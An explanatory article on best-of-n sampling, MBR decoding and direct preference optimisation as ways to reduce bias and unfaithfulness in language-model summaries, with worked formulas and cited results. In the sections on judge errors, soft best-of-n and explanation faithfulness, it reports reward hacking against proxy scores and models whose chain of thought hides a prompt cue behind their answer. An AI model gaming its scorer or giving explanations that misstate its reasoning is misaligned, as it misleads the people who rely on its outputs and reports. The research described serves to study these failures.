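# Best-of-n sampling and preference optimisation for reducing bias and unfaithfulness in language-model outputs

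## What counts as bias and unfaithfulness, and how are they scored?

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a set of weighted possibilities. Two requests for the same summary therefore usually produce different summaries, and one may be better, for example because it covers the whole argument while the other leaves out half. Best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both use this variation. Best-of-n sampling generates several texts for one request and keeps the one that an automatic scorer ranks highest. DPO trains the model on such rankings so that it writes more texts like those ranked highest.

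Best-of-n sampling and preference optimisation both push a model's output towards whatever the scorer rewards. Researchers have tried using them to reduce bias and unfaithfulness. Each term covers several problems, and a scorer built for one problem can miss another entirely.

### The procedure

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) studies summaries of what the political left or right thinks about a topic. One example uses an opinion article attacking Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. The article makes three main points: DeSantis has shown authoritarian tendencies throughout his time in office, his proposed election police would discourage legitimate election work, and his claim to run the freest state contradicts his restrictions on health, protest and education.

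1. The model writes n summaries from the same prompt. These are the candidates. Ri and colleagues used nine by default.
2. A judge, meaning any automatic scorer of outputs, gives each candidate a score.
3. In best-of-n sampling, also called reranking, the system returns the candidate with the highest score and discards the others. The model stays as it was.
4. In DPO, the developer instead builds preference pairs from the scored candidates, marking a higher-scoring text as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected, and trains the model to make chosen texts more probable relative to rejected ones. Afterwards the model can write a single summary with no judge on hand.

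Steps 3 and 4 are alternatives with the same first half. One way to build the pairs is to sample ten responses per request and pair the best with the worst, as *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) did.

A judge can be a prompted language model, a reward model or a factual-consistency metric. Ri and colleagues prompted a language model with the article, the summary and a five-point scale, on which 1 means that the summary has none of the main arguments, 3 that it has around half and 5 that it has all of them. A reward model, usually trained on pairs of texts with one marked as better, gives any text a single score in place of a human rater. Factual-consistency metrics are smaller models that estimate whether a source supports a given text.

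Whatever form the judge takes, its score is a proxy for true quality, which is what people want from the text. A candidate may win because it is the best summary or because it has some feature that the judge overrates, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Selection and training both move a model's outputs away from what it would have written without them. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the new distribution of outputs with that of the reference model, meaning the model before any selection or training. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if every possible text is exactly as likely as before. It is about one nat if the texts that now come out are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the reference model. A larger divergence means a larger change, which may make the outputs better or worse.

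### Three things called unfaithfulness

In work on summaries, faithfulness is the degree to which a text contains only what its source supports. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the input document. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document as hallucinations. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that isn't in it. For example, a BBC article named Labour's Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London. One system called him a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another made an extrinsic one by dating the election to 2016, a year that does not appear in the article.

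The year happened to be right, and opinions differ on whether that makes it acceptable. Maynez and colleagues thought that a summariser may draw on background knowledge if the result is true and improves the summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Allowing it would have had little practical value at the time, because human annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. For partisan summaries, the strict rule seems right anyway, because a summary of what the left believes credits people with an argument they did not make if it adds a true fact that the author never used.

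Factuality is agreement with facts about the world when there is no source text to check against. When there is one, an answer can be factual but unfaithful, or the reverse. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the input. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false answer that the model did not make up. A model whose training data stop in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, which was false by late 2024 because Paris had since hosted the games.

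Bang and colleagues distinguish factuality from faithfulness by the reference used to check each. Checking factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial. Checking faithfulness requires only the article and the summary, so it is easier to automate. The remedies also differ. A model that declines to answer when uncertain will fabricate less without gaining knowledge, and a judge that penalises only false statements would reward it for declining.

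The meaning of "hallucination" varies between papers. Maynez and colleagues used "extrinsic hallucination" for content that goes beyond the input document, whereas Bang and colleagues use it for content inconsistent with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows the newer usage and includes a short history of the shift.

Explanation faithfulness concerns how a model accounts for its own answers, for example in a chain of thought, the series of reasoning steps that many models write before answering. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees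 a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but incorrect explanation of how the model reached it. They also argue that human raters cannot score faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

To test for unfaithfulness, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and keep the cases where the model switches to B. They count the written reasoning as unfaithful if it leaves out the cue. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which the reasoning must acknowledge the cue as the reason for the answer, not just mention it.

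Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, since any short text must leave out most of what went on in the network. They ran the cue test on three small models and found at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful in every setting, in line with earlier work. They then ran other tests on the failures, including one that replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changes. In some models, more than half of the failures passed one of these tests.

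They also sampled each model repeatedly. With the professor cue, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the cue at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the cue was in metadata or in black squares marking the answer. So the objection holds only for some cues, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all such reasoning is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, but there is still no agreed measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests are all proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results vary across tasks and models.

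A judge that reads only the finished text is poorly suited to scoring this kind of unfaithfulness. It can compare a summary with an article, but, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, it has no access to the process that produced the answer.

### Counting key points

For summaries, Ri and colleagues turned faithfulness into arithmetic and paired it with coverage, the share of the source's key points that a text includes. Annotators highlighted the most important excerpts in the source articles, and a language model rewrote each excerpt as a single key point. Two ratios follow:

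Coverage = supported points included ÷ all key points in the source

Faithfulness = supported points included ÷ all points included

Readers who know information retrieval will recognise recall and precision. Take a source with five key points and three possible summaries of it:

| Summary | Supported points | Unsupported points | Coverage | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | 3 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
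| Very short | 1 | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Padded | 5 | 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

The very short summary is perfectly faithful because it has almost no content. Scoring faithfulness alone would rank it above the typical summary, and best-of-n sampling would then select the least informative candidate. Scoring only coverage would favour the padded summary. Ri and colleagues therefore scored candidates on both.

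Unsupported points, in their scheme, include points taken from the opposing side and points whose meaning the summary reverses. They wrote a deliberately poor summary of the DeSantis article that keeps the charge of authoritarianism and the contradiction about freedom, but falsely says the article praises the election police for protecting democracy and urges Trump to put the party's interests ahead of his pride. The summary includes two of a possible three supported points, so coverage is 0.67, and two of its four points are supported, so faithfulness is 0.50. It is fluent and on topic, and a reader who had not seen the article might well accept it.

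The formulas are exact, but choosing the points that go into them is a matter of judgement. Ri and colleagues had pairs of annotators mark the same five documents and measured how much their highlights overlapped. For source articles the overlap averaged 0.67, against 0.24 for random highlights; for summaries it was 0.92 against 0.65. Agreement was well above chance, but people agreed less about what mattered in an article than about what a summary contained, so the denominator of coverage is the least reliable number in the scheme. Every point also has the same weight, so omitting the central argument lowers the score no more than omitting a side remark. The judge in step 2 doesn't have the annotators' list and estimates the ratios from the two texts.

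### Kinds of bias

Ri and colleagues treat a summary as unbiased to the extent that it does well on these two measures, so bias in their experiment means leaving out part of one side's case or adding things that side did not argue. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of bias, and other researchers measure different things.

One form of bias is uneven coverage of viewpoints, which arises when a single summary has to cover sources that disagree. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) scores news summaries against two competing standards of even coverage: equal space for left, centre and right, and space in proportion to the articles supplied. If six of the articles are left-leaning, two centrist and two right-leaning, a summary that divides its sentences 60/20/20 is perfectly proportional but has a 40-point gap on the equality measure.

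*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to proportionality, that sources repeat each other. If two thirds of a product's reviews are positive and mostly make the same two points, while the negative third covers four different points, a proportional summary has to repeat itself to give the positive side its share. The paper's alternative, Equal Coverage, requires that a random source document be equally likely to support a random summary sentence whichever side the document is on. The score is the average gap between each side's probability and the overall probability, so zero is perfectly even. If the probability is 0.30 for left-leaning documents and 0.10 for an equal number of right-leaning ones, the overall probability is 0.20 and the score is 0.10.

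Li and colleagues also score whole collections of summaries, because a system that always tilts left can have the same average score per summary as one that alternates between left and right. A judge that scores candidates one request at a time cannot detect that pattern. General similarity to the sources is also little protection against bias. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses earlier work which found that opinion summarisers may suppress minority views even when their summaries are close in meaning to the sources.

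Partisan wording or framing is a separate fault, which a text can have even when every fact is correct and both sides are present. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms for chatbot answers: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant with charged language, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing political questions without good reason. A language model grades each answer against these on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most biased. Only the fourth form is about coverage. Most of the others concern tone and voice, which key-point counts don't measure.

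Neutral wording can also conflict with faithfulness. Huang and colleagues measure, among other things, the share of sentences with neutral sentiment and how closely the sentiment towards named people or organisations matches that in the sources. An accurate summary of the DeSantis article has to convey hostility to DeSantis, which improves its score on the second measure but may worsen its score on the first. Attribution partly resolves this conflict. A summary that opens with "The article contends that" reports a partisan view without adopting it, though a sentiment classifier may still count the sentence as negative.

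*EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), a pair of Spanish and Catalan test sets, defines social bias as unequal treatment of social groups that arises from historical and structural differences in power. The form that matters most here is stereotyping, which *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines as negative and generally immutable abstractions about a labelled group. Some tests use a looser definition, in which the generalisation need not be negative. For example, Ferreira and colleagues have a model fill in the missing pronoun in a sentence about a client who hears a good review of a toolmaker's service, and they count how often it picks the gender that people associate with the trade.

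A stereotype in a summary may come from the model or from the article. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, ask that a summariser reflect its source without amplifying the source's bias. They reject requiring every summary to give all groups equal space, because a model would then have to correct its source and so misreport it. To test for amplification, they swapped male and female names and pronouns in real news stories and compared the resulting summaries. In one example, a model given the female version described Melissa Levin as the company's "first female executive", which the article did not support. A judge that checks only for support in the source should catch this error, which is both unfaithful and biased, but it would miss a stereotype that was already in the article.

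## How does picking the best of several samples change the output?

Best-of-n sampling draws n texts independently from the model and returns the one that a judge scores highest, breaking ties at random. Even a good judge can only choose among the texts the model writes. Any difference between the returned text and an ordinary sample therefore comes from the selection, and some of that difference depends only on n, whatever the judge measures.

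### How often the winner beats an ordinary sample

If scores are continuous, so that two texts never tie, the text chosen by best-of-n sampling outscores a fresh sample from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), or 0.90 with nine candidates. The n candidates and the fresh sample all come from the same source, so each of the n + 1 texts has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having the top score. The fresh sample beats the chosen text only if it has that top score.

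Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this argument and prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when ties are possible and count as half a win. Ties matter when the scale is coarse. If a fifth of a model's summaries score 5 on a five-point scale, the selected summary's win rate against a fresh sample can't exceed 0.90 even with a thousand candidates, because the fresh sample also scores 5, and so ties, a fifth of the time.

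The win probability is not evidence of true quality. A judge that scored texts at random would also give a win probability of 0.90 for nine candidates, although the selected texts would be no better than the rest. If researchers measure the win rate with the same judge that made the selection, the result mostly reflects the number of candidates, n.

### How far the outputs move

To find the KL divergence from the reference model, replace each score with its percentile u among the model's own outputs. Fresh samples are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. All n candidates fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a fresh sample. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected texts. For the winner, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

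KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates (n) | Chance of beating a fresh sample, at most | KL divergence in nats, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that can write only two texts, each with probability one half. Selection can at most double the probability of the better text, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula also overestimates the divergence when a real model answers "What is the capital of France?", because most of its samples are the same. If no single text has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2n(n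 − 1)δ. Any particular paragraph-long summary usually has a tiny probability, so for summaries the formula's value of 1.31 nats at n = 9 is close to the true divergence.

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-nine sampling can make any text at most nine times as likely. A summary that the model would write once in 10,000 attempts will appear at most nine times in 10,000. The method is therefore fairly conservative, but it can't supply what the model almost never writes.

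An alternative is to keep sampling until a text's score passes a threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a tenth of samples pass, this takes ten attempts on average. The accepted text outscores a fresh sample with probability 0.95 (its win rate), and the output distribution diverges from the model's by 2.30 nats. Best-of-ten sampling has a win rate of 0.91 and a divergence of 1.40 nats. Rewind-and-repeat therefore has a higher win rate for the same average number of samples, but it moves the outputs further from the model. At equal divergence, best-of-n has the higher win rate, and in Beirami and colleagues' examples it came close to the highest that any method could reach.

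### What the pool contains

Picking the best candidate doesn't help if every candidate is bad. If 30% of a model's summaries are faithful, the probability that all nine candidates are unfaithful is 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04, so the pool contains at least one faithful summary with probability 0.96. With sixteen candidates, that probability is above 0.99.

That calculation assumes a 30% rate on every request, but real requests differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average solve rate of 27% on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one for 96% of them. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

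Summaries could behave the same way. A model that writes faithful summaries 60% of the time for half of the articles, and never for the other half, averages 30%. Nine samples per article would include a faithful summary for only half of the articles, and more samples would hardly change that. To know what best-of-n can achieve, a developer therefore needs the rate for each article as well as the average.

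Drawing some candidates from a second model has limited benefit, because models tend to fail on the same requests. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across MATH problems. Mixing the two would have improved results by about 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6.

### The ceiling from false acceptances

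The judge also makes mistakes. Take the same model, faithful 30% of the time on every request, and a pass/fail judge that accepts 90% of faithful summaries and 20% of unfaithful ones. Each new candidate falls into one of four groups with these probabilities:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Unfaithful | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.56 |

The judge accepts 41% of candidates, and the system returns one of the accepted texts at random. That text is faithful with probability 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66. A larger n doesn't change this, because it brings in accepted unfaithful texts at the same rate as accepted faithful ones. It only makes it more likely that the judge accepts something. Iyengar proves the general formula, which for these numbers is

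Chance of returning a faithful text = (0.27/0.41) × (1 − 0.59ⁿ)

The chance of selecting a faithful summary is 27% with one candidate, 52% with three and 65% with nine, and it never exceeds 66%, however many candidates are sampled. A pool of nine contains a faithful summary 96% of the time, so the judge's errors lower the chance of selecting one by about 30 percentage points.

With a single candidate, the judge makes the results worse. The model alone would have been faithful 30% of the time, but the judge discards a tenth of the faithful summaries and there is no second candidate to replace them. Iyengar observed this with an AI agent fixing real software bugs from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

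False acceptances matter more for the ceiling than false rejections. If the judge accepted 10% of unfaithful summaries instead of 20%, the ceiling would rise from 66% to 79%. If it instead accepted every faithful summary, the ceiling would rise only to 68%. A better writer also raises the ceiling, to 87% if 60% of candidates are faithful and the judge is the original one. *T1* (2025) proves a related result for best-of-n in a toy model with two equally likely outputs. In that model, a judge that catches more wrong outputs raises the chance of returning the right one at any n of two or more.

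Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much repeated sampling can improve results on programming tasks. They selected programs that passed the unit tests supplied with each task, and treated a program as correct if it also passed a much larger hidden set. Many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the unit tests were wrong.

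They then added a penalty for wrong programs that passed the tests. When the penalty was four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. Models solve the easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The same reasoning would apply to a publisher who considers a summary that misreports an author worse than no summary.

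The ceiling is calculated the same way for any subject, but the size of the effect varies. Unit tests in this experiment never rejected a correct program, whereas language-model judges both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Iyengar tested eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. On average, they accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, the ceiling for the 30% faithful model above would be 44%. Checking a mathematical answer differs from checking a summary against an article, so this isn't an estimate for summaries, but it does suggest that a false acceptance rate of 20% can't be assumed.

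Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. When Iyengar replaced one judgement with a majority vote of nine, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers and raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. In general, voting lowers the ceiling on the success rate if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones.

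A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the text. Iyengar found that unit tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A developer who switches to a stronger model therefore can't assume that the judge's error rate will stay the same. Iyengar's result is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weak models have the lower ceiling, because a weak model writes so many wrong programs that even a small accepted share can outnumber its correct ones.

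Ordinary best-of-n sampling uses graded scores, so its ceiling depends on the highest-scoring texts. With a five-point judge, the chance of returning a faithful summary approaches the share of 5s that are faithful as n grows. This may be better or worse than accepting anything above a pass mark. Iyengar compared pass/fail judging with picking the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak judges. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for pass/fail judging. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, against 46–49% for a single pass/fail judgement. If the texts with the highest scores are worse than those just below them, true quality will eventually fall as n grows, which is a form of reward hacking.

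### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n sampling always returns the top score, even if the judge has overrated that text and a nearly equal score belongs to a better one. Soft best-of-n makes the choice partly random. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw n candidates and score them, as before.
2. Choose a positive number λ, which controls how much the scores count.
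3. Give each candidate the weight e^(λ × score).
4. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they become probabilities.
5. Draw one candidate according to those probabilities and return it.

If three candidates score 5, 4 and 2, their chances of being picked are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% with λ = 1. With λ = 3, the top candidate's chance rises to 95%. As λ approaches zero, all three become equally likely, which is the same as not using the judge. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

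Exponential weights give the highest possible average score for a given KL divergence from the original model. Applying them means multiplying each text's original probability by e^(λ × score) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Doing this exactly would require summing over every text the model could write, so soft best-of-n approximates it with n samples.

Khalaf and colleagues tested whether the softer choice protects against a faulty proxy score. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy score that matched true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. When the reversal was confined to the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n once there were around 50 candidates. The test is artificial because they put the fault where a softer choice would help. In a second experiment,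 small reward models learned from a larger one that stood in for true quality, and a well-chosen λ again avoided the loss of true quality where one occurred. When a proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, the best λ was zero.

Choosing λ is difficult because Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method needs a set of responses with both proxy scores and trusted measurements of true quality, for instance from a much more expensive judge. With nine candidates and a roughly accurate judge, softening may simply lose some of the benefit of selection.

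### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Another approach is to choose the candidate that agrees most with the others. This is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding:

1. Draw n candidates from the model.
2. Take one candidate and have the judge score it against each of the others in turn, treating the other text as if it were a model answer.
3. Average those scores.
4. Repeat for every candidate, and return the one with the highest average.

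The name comes from decision theory. The average estimates how well a text would score if the ideal answer were drawn from the model, and picking the text with the highest average minimises the expected loss.

If eight of nine summaries of the DeSantis article report that it attacks his election police and one reports that it praises them, the ninth will score badly in nearly every comparison, however fluent it is. But if the model misreads the article in the same way six times out of nine, MBR will probably pick a misreading, whereas a judge that checks each summary against the article could still pick one of the three good ones. This loss can be large. In data that Iyengar reanalysed, a simple relative of MBR that returns the most common short answer stayed near 43% correct on MATH, even after the pool had grown to contain a correct answer for 98% of problems.

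Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, compared MBR with best-of-n using the same judges for both. They drew 30 candidates per request from each of five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next piece of text. GPT-4o graded the results on two sets of general requests. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports how often an answer beats one by GPT-4, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

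With a judge called Prometheus-2-7B, best-of-n raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 1.7 percentage points on average and MBR raised it by 3.6. On MT-Bench they repeated the comparison with four more judges. The average gains over greedy decoding were:

| Judge | Best-of-n | MBR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7b | −0.01 | +0.22 |
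| JudgeLM-33b | +0.01 | +0.31 |
| Llama3-70b-Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 |

MBR beat best-of-n in all 25 combinations of model and judge. With three of the five judges, best-of-n barely improved on greedy decoding. Wu and colleagues suggest that these judges are poor at scoring an answer on its own, and that averaging over many comparisons evens out individual mistakes. MBR's results also depended on how it compared answers. With simple word overlap, it gained 1.3 points on AlpacaEval, less than best-of-n with Prometheus, and with a general text-similarity model it lost 1.4.

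This result may not carry over to faithful summaries. Wu and colleagues measured the overall quality of answers to open-ended requests, most of which have no source text. A judge of summaries can compare them with the original article, so it has less need for reference answers. Their judges are also weak by current standards, and if the gap exists because they judge poorly without a reference, better judges should narrow it.

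One way to combine MBR with best-of-n is to add a multiple of each candidate's average agreement with the others to its judge score. Suppose one summary has a judge score of 5 and an average agreement of 2, and another has 4 on both. Best-of-n picks the first, but with equal weights the totals are 7 and 8, so the hybrid picks the second. The agreement term makes unusual texts less likely to be picked, which helps if a high score for an unusual text is likely to be a judging error but hurts if the unusual text is the only faithful one.

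### What it costs

Best-of-n requires n generations and n judgements for every request. To summarise a 1,000-word article in 100 words with best-of-nine sampling, the model writes 900 words instead of 100. The judge then reads the article along with each summary, about 9,900 words in total, and twice that if it scores coverage and faithfulness in separate passes. Running the generations in parallel means the user need not wait nine times as long, but it doesn't reduce the computation.

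MBR needs the same n generations but n(n − 1) judgements, because it compares every candidate with every other. That is 72 judgements for nine candidates and 870 for thirty. When Wu and colleagues timed it with twelve candidates, judging took up most of the extra time. They varied n for only one model, and both methods stopped improving at around 20 candidates.

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) finds that judges that output a score directly are more practical under realistic budgets than judges that first write out their reasoning. Iyengar studied how to divide a fixed budget between generating candidates and judging them when one judgement uses as much of the budget as one generation. Nine judgements per candidate was never the best choice. A single judgement per candidate was about right for MATH-500 but lost 2.6 percentage points on GPQA.

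With a pass/fail judge, the system can stop at the first accepted text, because later candidates don't improve the chance of success. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest tasks, this saved 5–25% of the budget with about the same success rate. Ordinary best-of-n can't stop early, because the last candidate may have the highest score. A developer who expects many similar requests can instead use DPO to do the sampling and judging during training, so that each request then needs only one generation.

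## How does direct preference optimisation train a model on ranked samples?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on both the chosen and the rejected texts in preference pairs, whereas training it to imitate the chosen texts would make no use of the rejected ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the developer first trains a reward model on preference pairs, then has the language model write new texts and adjusts it to raise their reward. DPO has the same goal but trains the language model directly on the pairs.

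### The derivation

For a given request, let r(y) be the reward of a text y, π(y) its probability under the model being trained, and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model.

**1. The goal.** RLHF looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

β sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the reference model. With β = 0.1, one nat of divergence cancels out 0.1 of reward. Without the penalty, the optimal model would always write the top-scoring text.

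**2. The solution.** The model that achieves this maximum is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. These are the exponential weights of soft best-of-n, with λ = 1/β. To see why they are optimal, rewrite the goal as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term is the same for every model, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

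**3. The reward as a ratio.** Z is impractical to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Every trained model therefore implies a reward function. The implied reward of a text is, up to a constant, β times the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability after training and its probability before.

**4. Pairwise choice.** The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that text A beats text B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference in reward matters, so the unknown β ln Z cancels because it is the same for both texts.

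**5. The loss.** Substituting step 3 into step 4 gives the probability that the model's implied rewards assign to the order in the data. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Both probabilities in each ratio are easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to each successive token in a text, and the text's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities.

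The Bradley–Terry assumption fits a judge's ranking imperfectly. It treats each comparison as partly random, whereas a judge that gives one text a 5 and another a 4 always puts them in the same order. A pair scored 5 and 4 also counts as much as a pair scored 5 and 1. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (*Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, 2024) point out that the loss keeps falling until the implied probability reaches 1, which would take an infinite log-ratio. In practice, therefore, both β and the number of training steps limit how far the model moves.

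### A worked example

This example uses β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, though they used 0.5 for summaries. Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the implied probability is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of training.

| | Change in chosen text's log-probability | Change in rejected text's log-probability | Gap | Loss |
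| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −2 | −7 | 5 | 0.474 |

Multiplying the 5-nat gap by β gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the model now implies a 62% chance that the chosen text is better. The loss is the same in the second and third rows, even though the chosen text has become e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely in the second and 7.4 times less likely in the third.

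The size of each training step also depends on the gap. Each pair's weight is 1 minus the implied probability, so it is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 once the gap is 5 nats. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises the probability of chosen texts and lowers that of rejected ones without this weighting. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when".

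### When the chosen text becomes less likely

Probabilities sum to 1, so if both texts in a pair lose probability, other texts must gain it. The training loss does not control which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen texts. They call it benign if the texts that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

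Several groups had already reported the effect and attributed it to limited model capacity, the large number of training examples or the length of the responses. Razin and colleagues tested these explanations by training on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the gains went to variants such as "yes".

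Their explanation concerns the vectors inside the model. The model represents its current state as one vector and each word as another, and a word is more likely the larger its inner product with the state. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose, for illustration, that each vector has two numbers, one for negation and one for brevity:

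- "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1).
- "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1).
- The inner product of that direction with each word is 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 2 for "Yes".

The negation that "No" and "Never" share works against both words, and "Yes" gains the most. Real training also adjusts the vectors of "No" and "Never", which helps "No", so the opposite word doesn't always gain the most.

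For longer texts, displacement also depends on how similar the model's internal vectors are for the chosen and rejected texts. Razin and colleagues scored this similarity and trained on groups of 512 pairs at different levels of it. The most similar pairs caused the largest falls in the chosen texts' probability, while the least similar pairs raised it. Edit distance, an earlier proposal that counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data.

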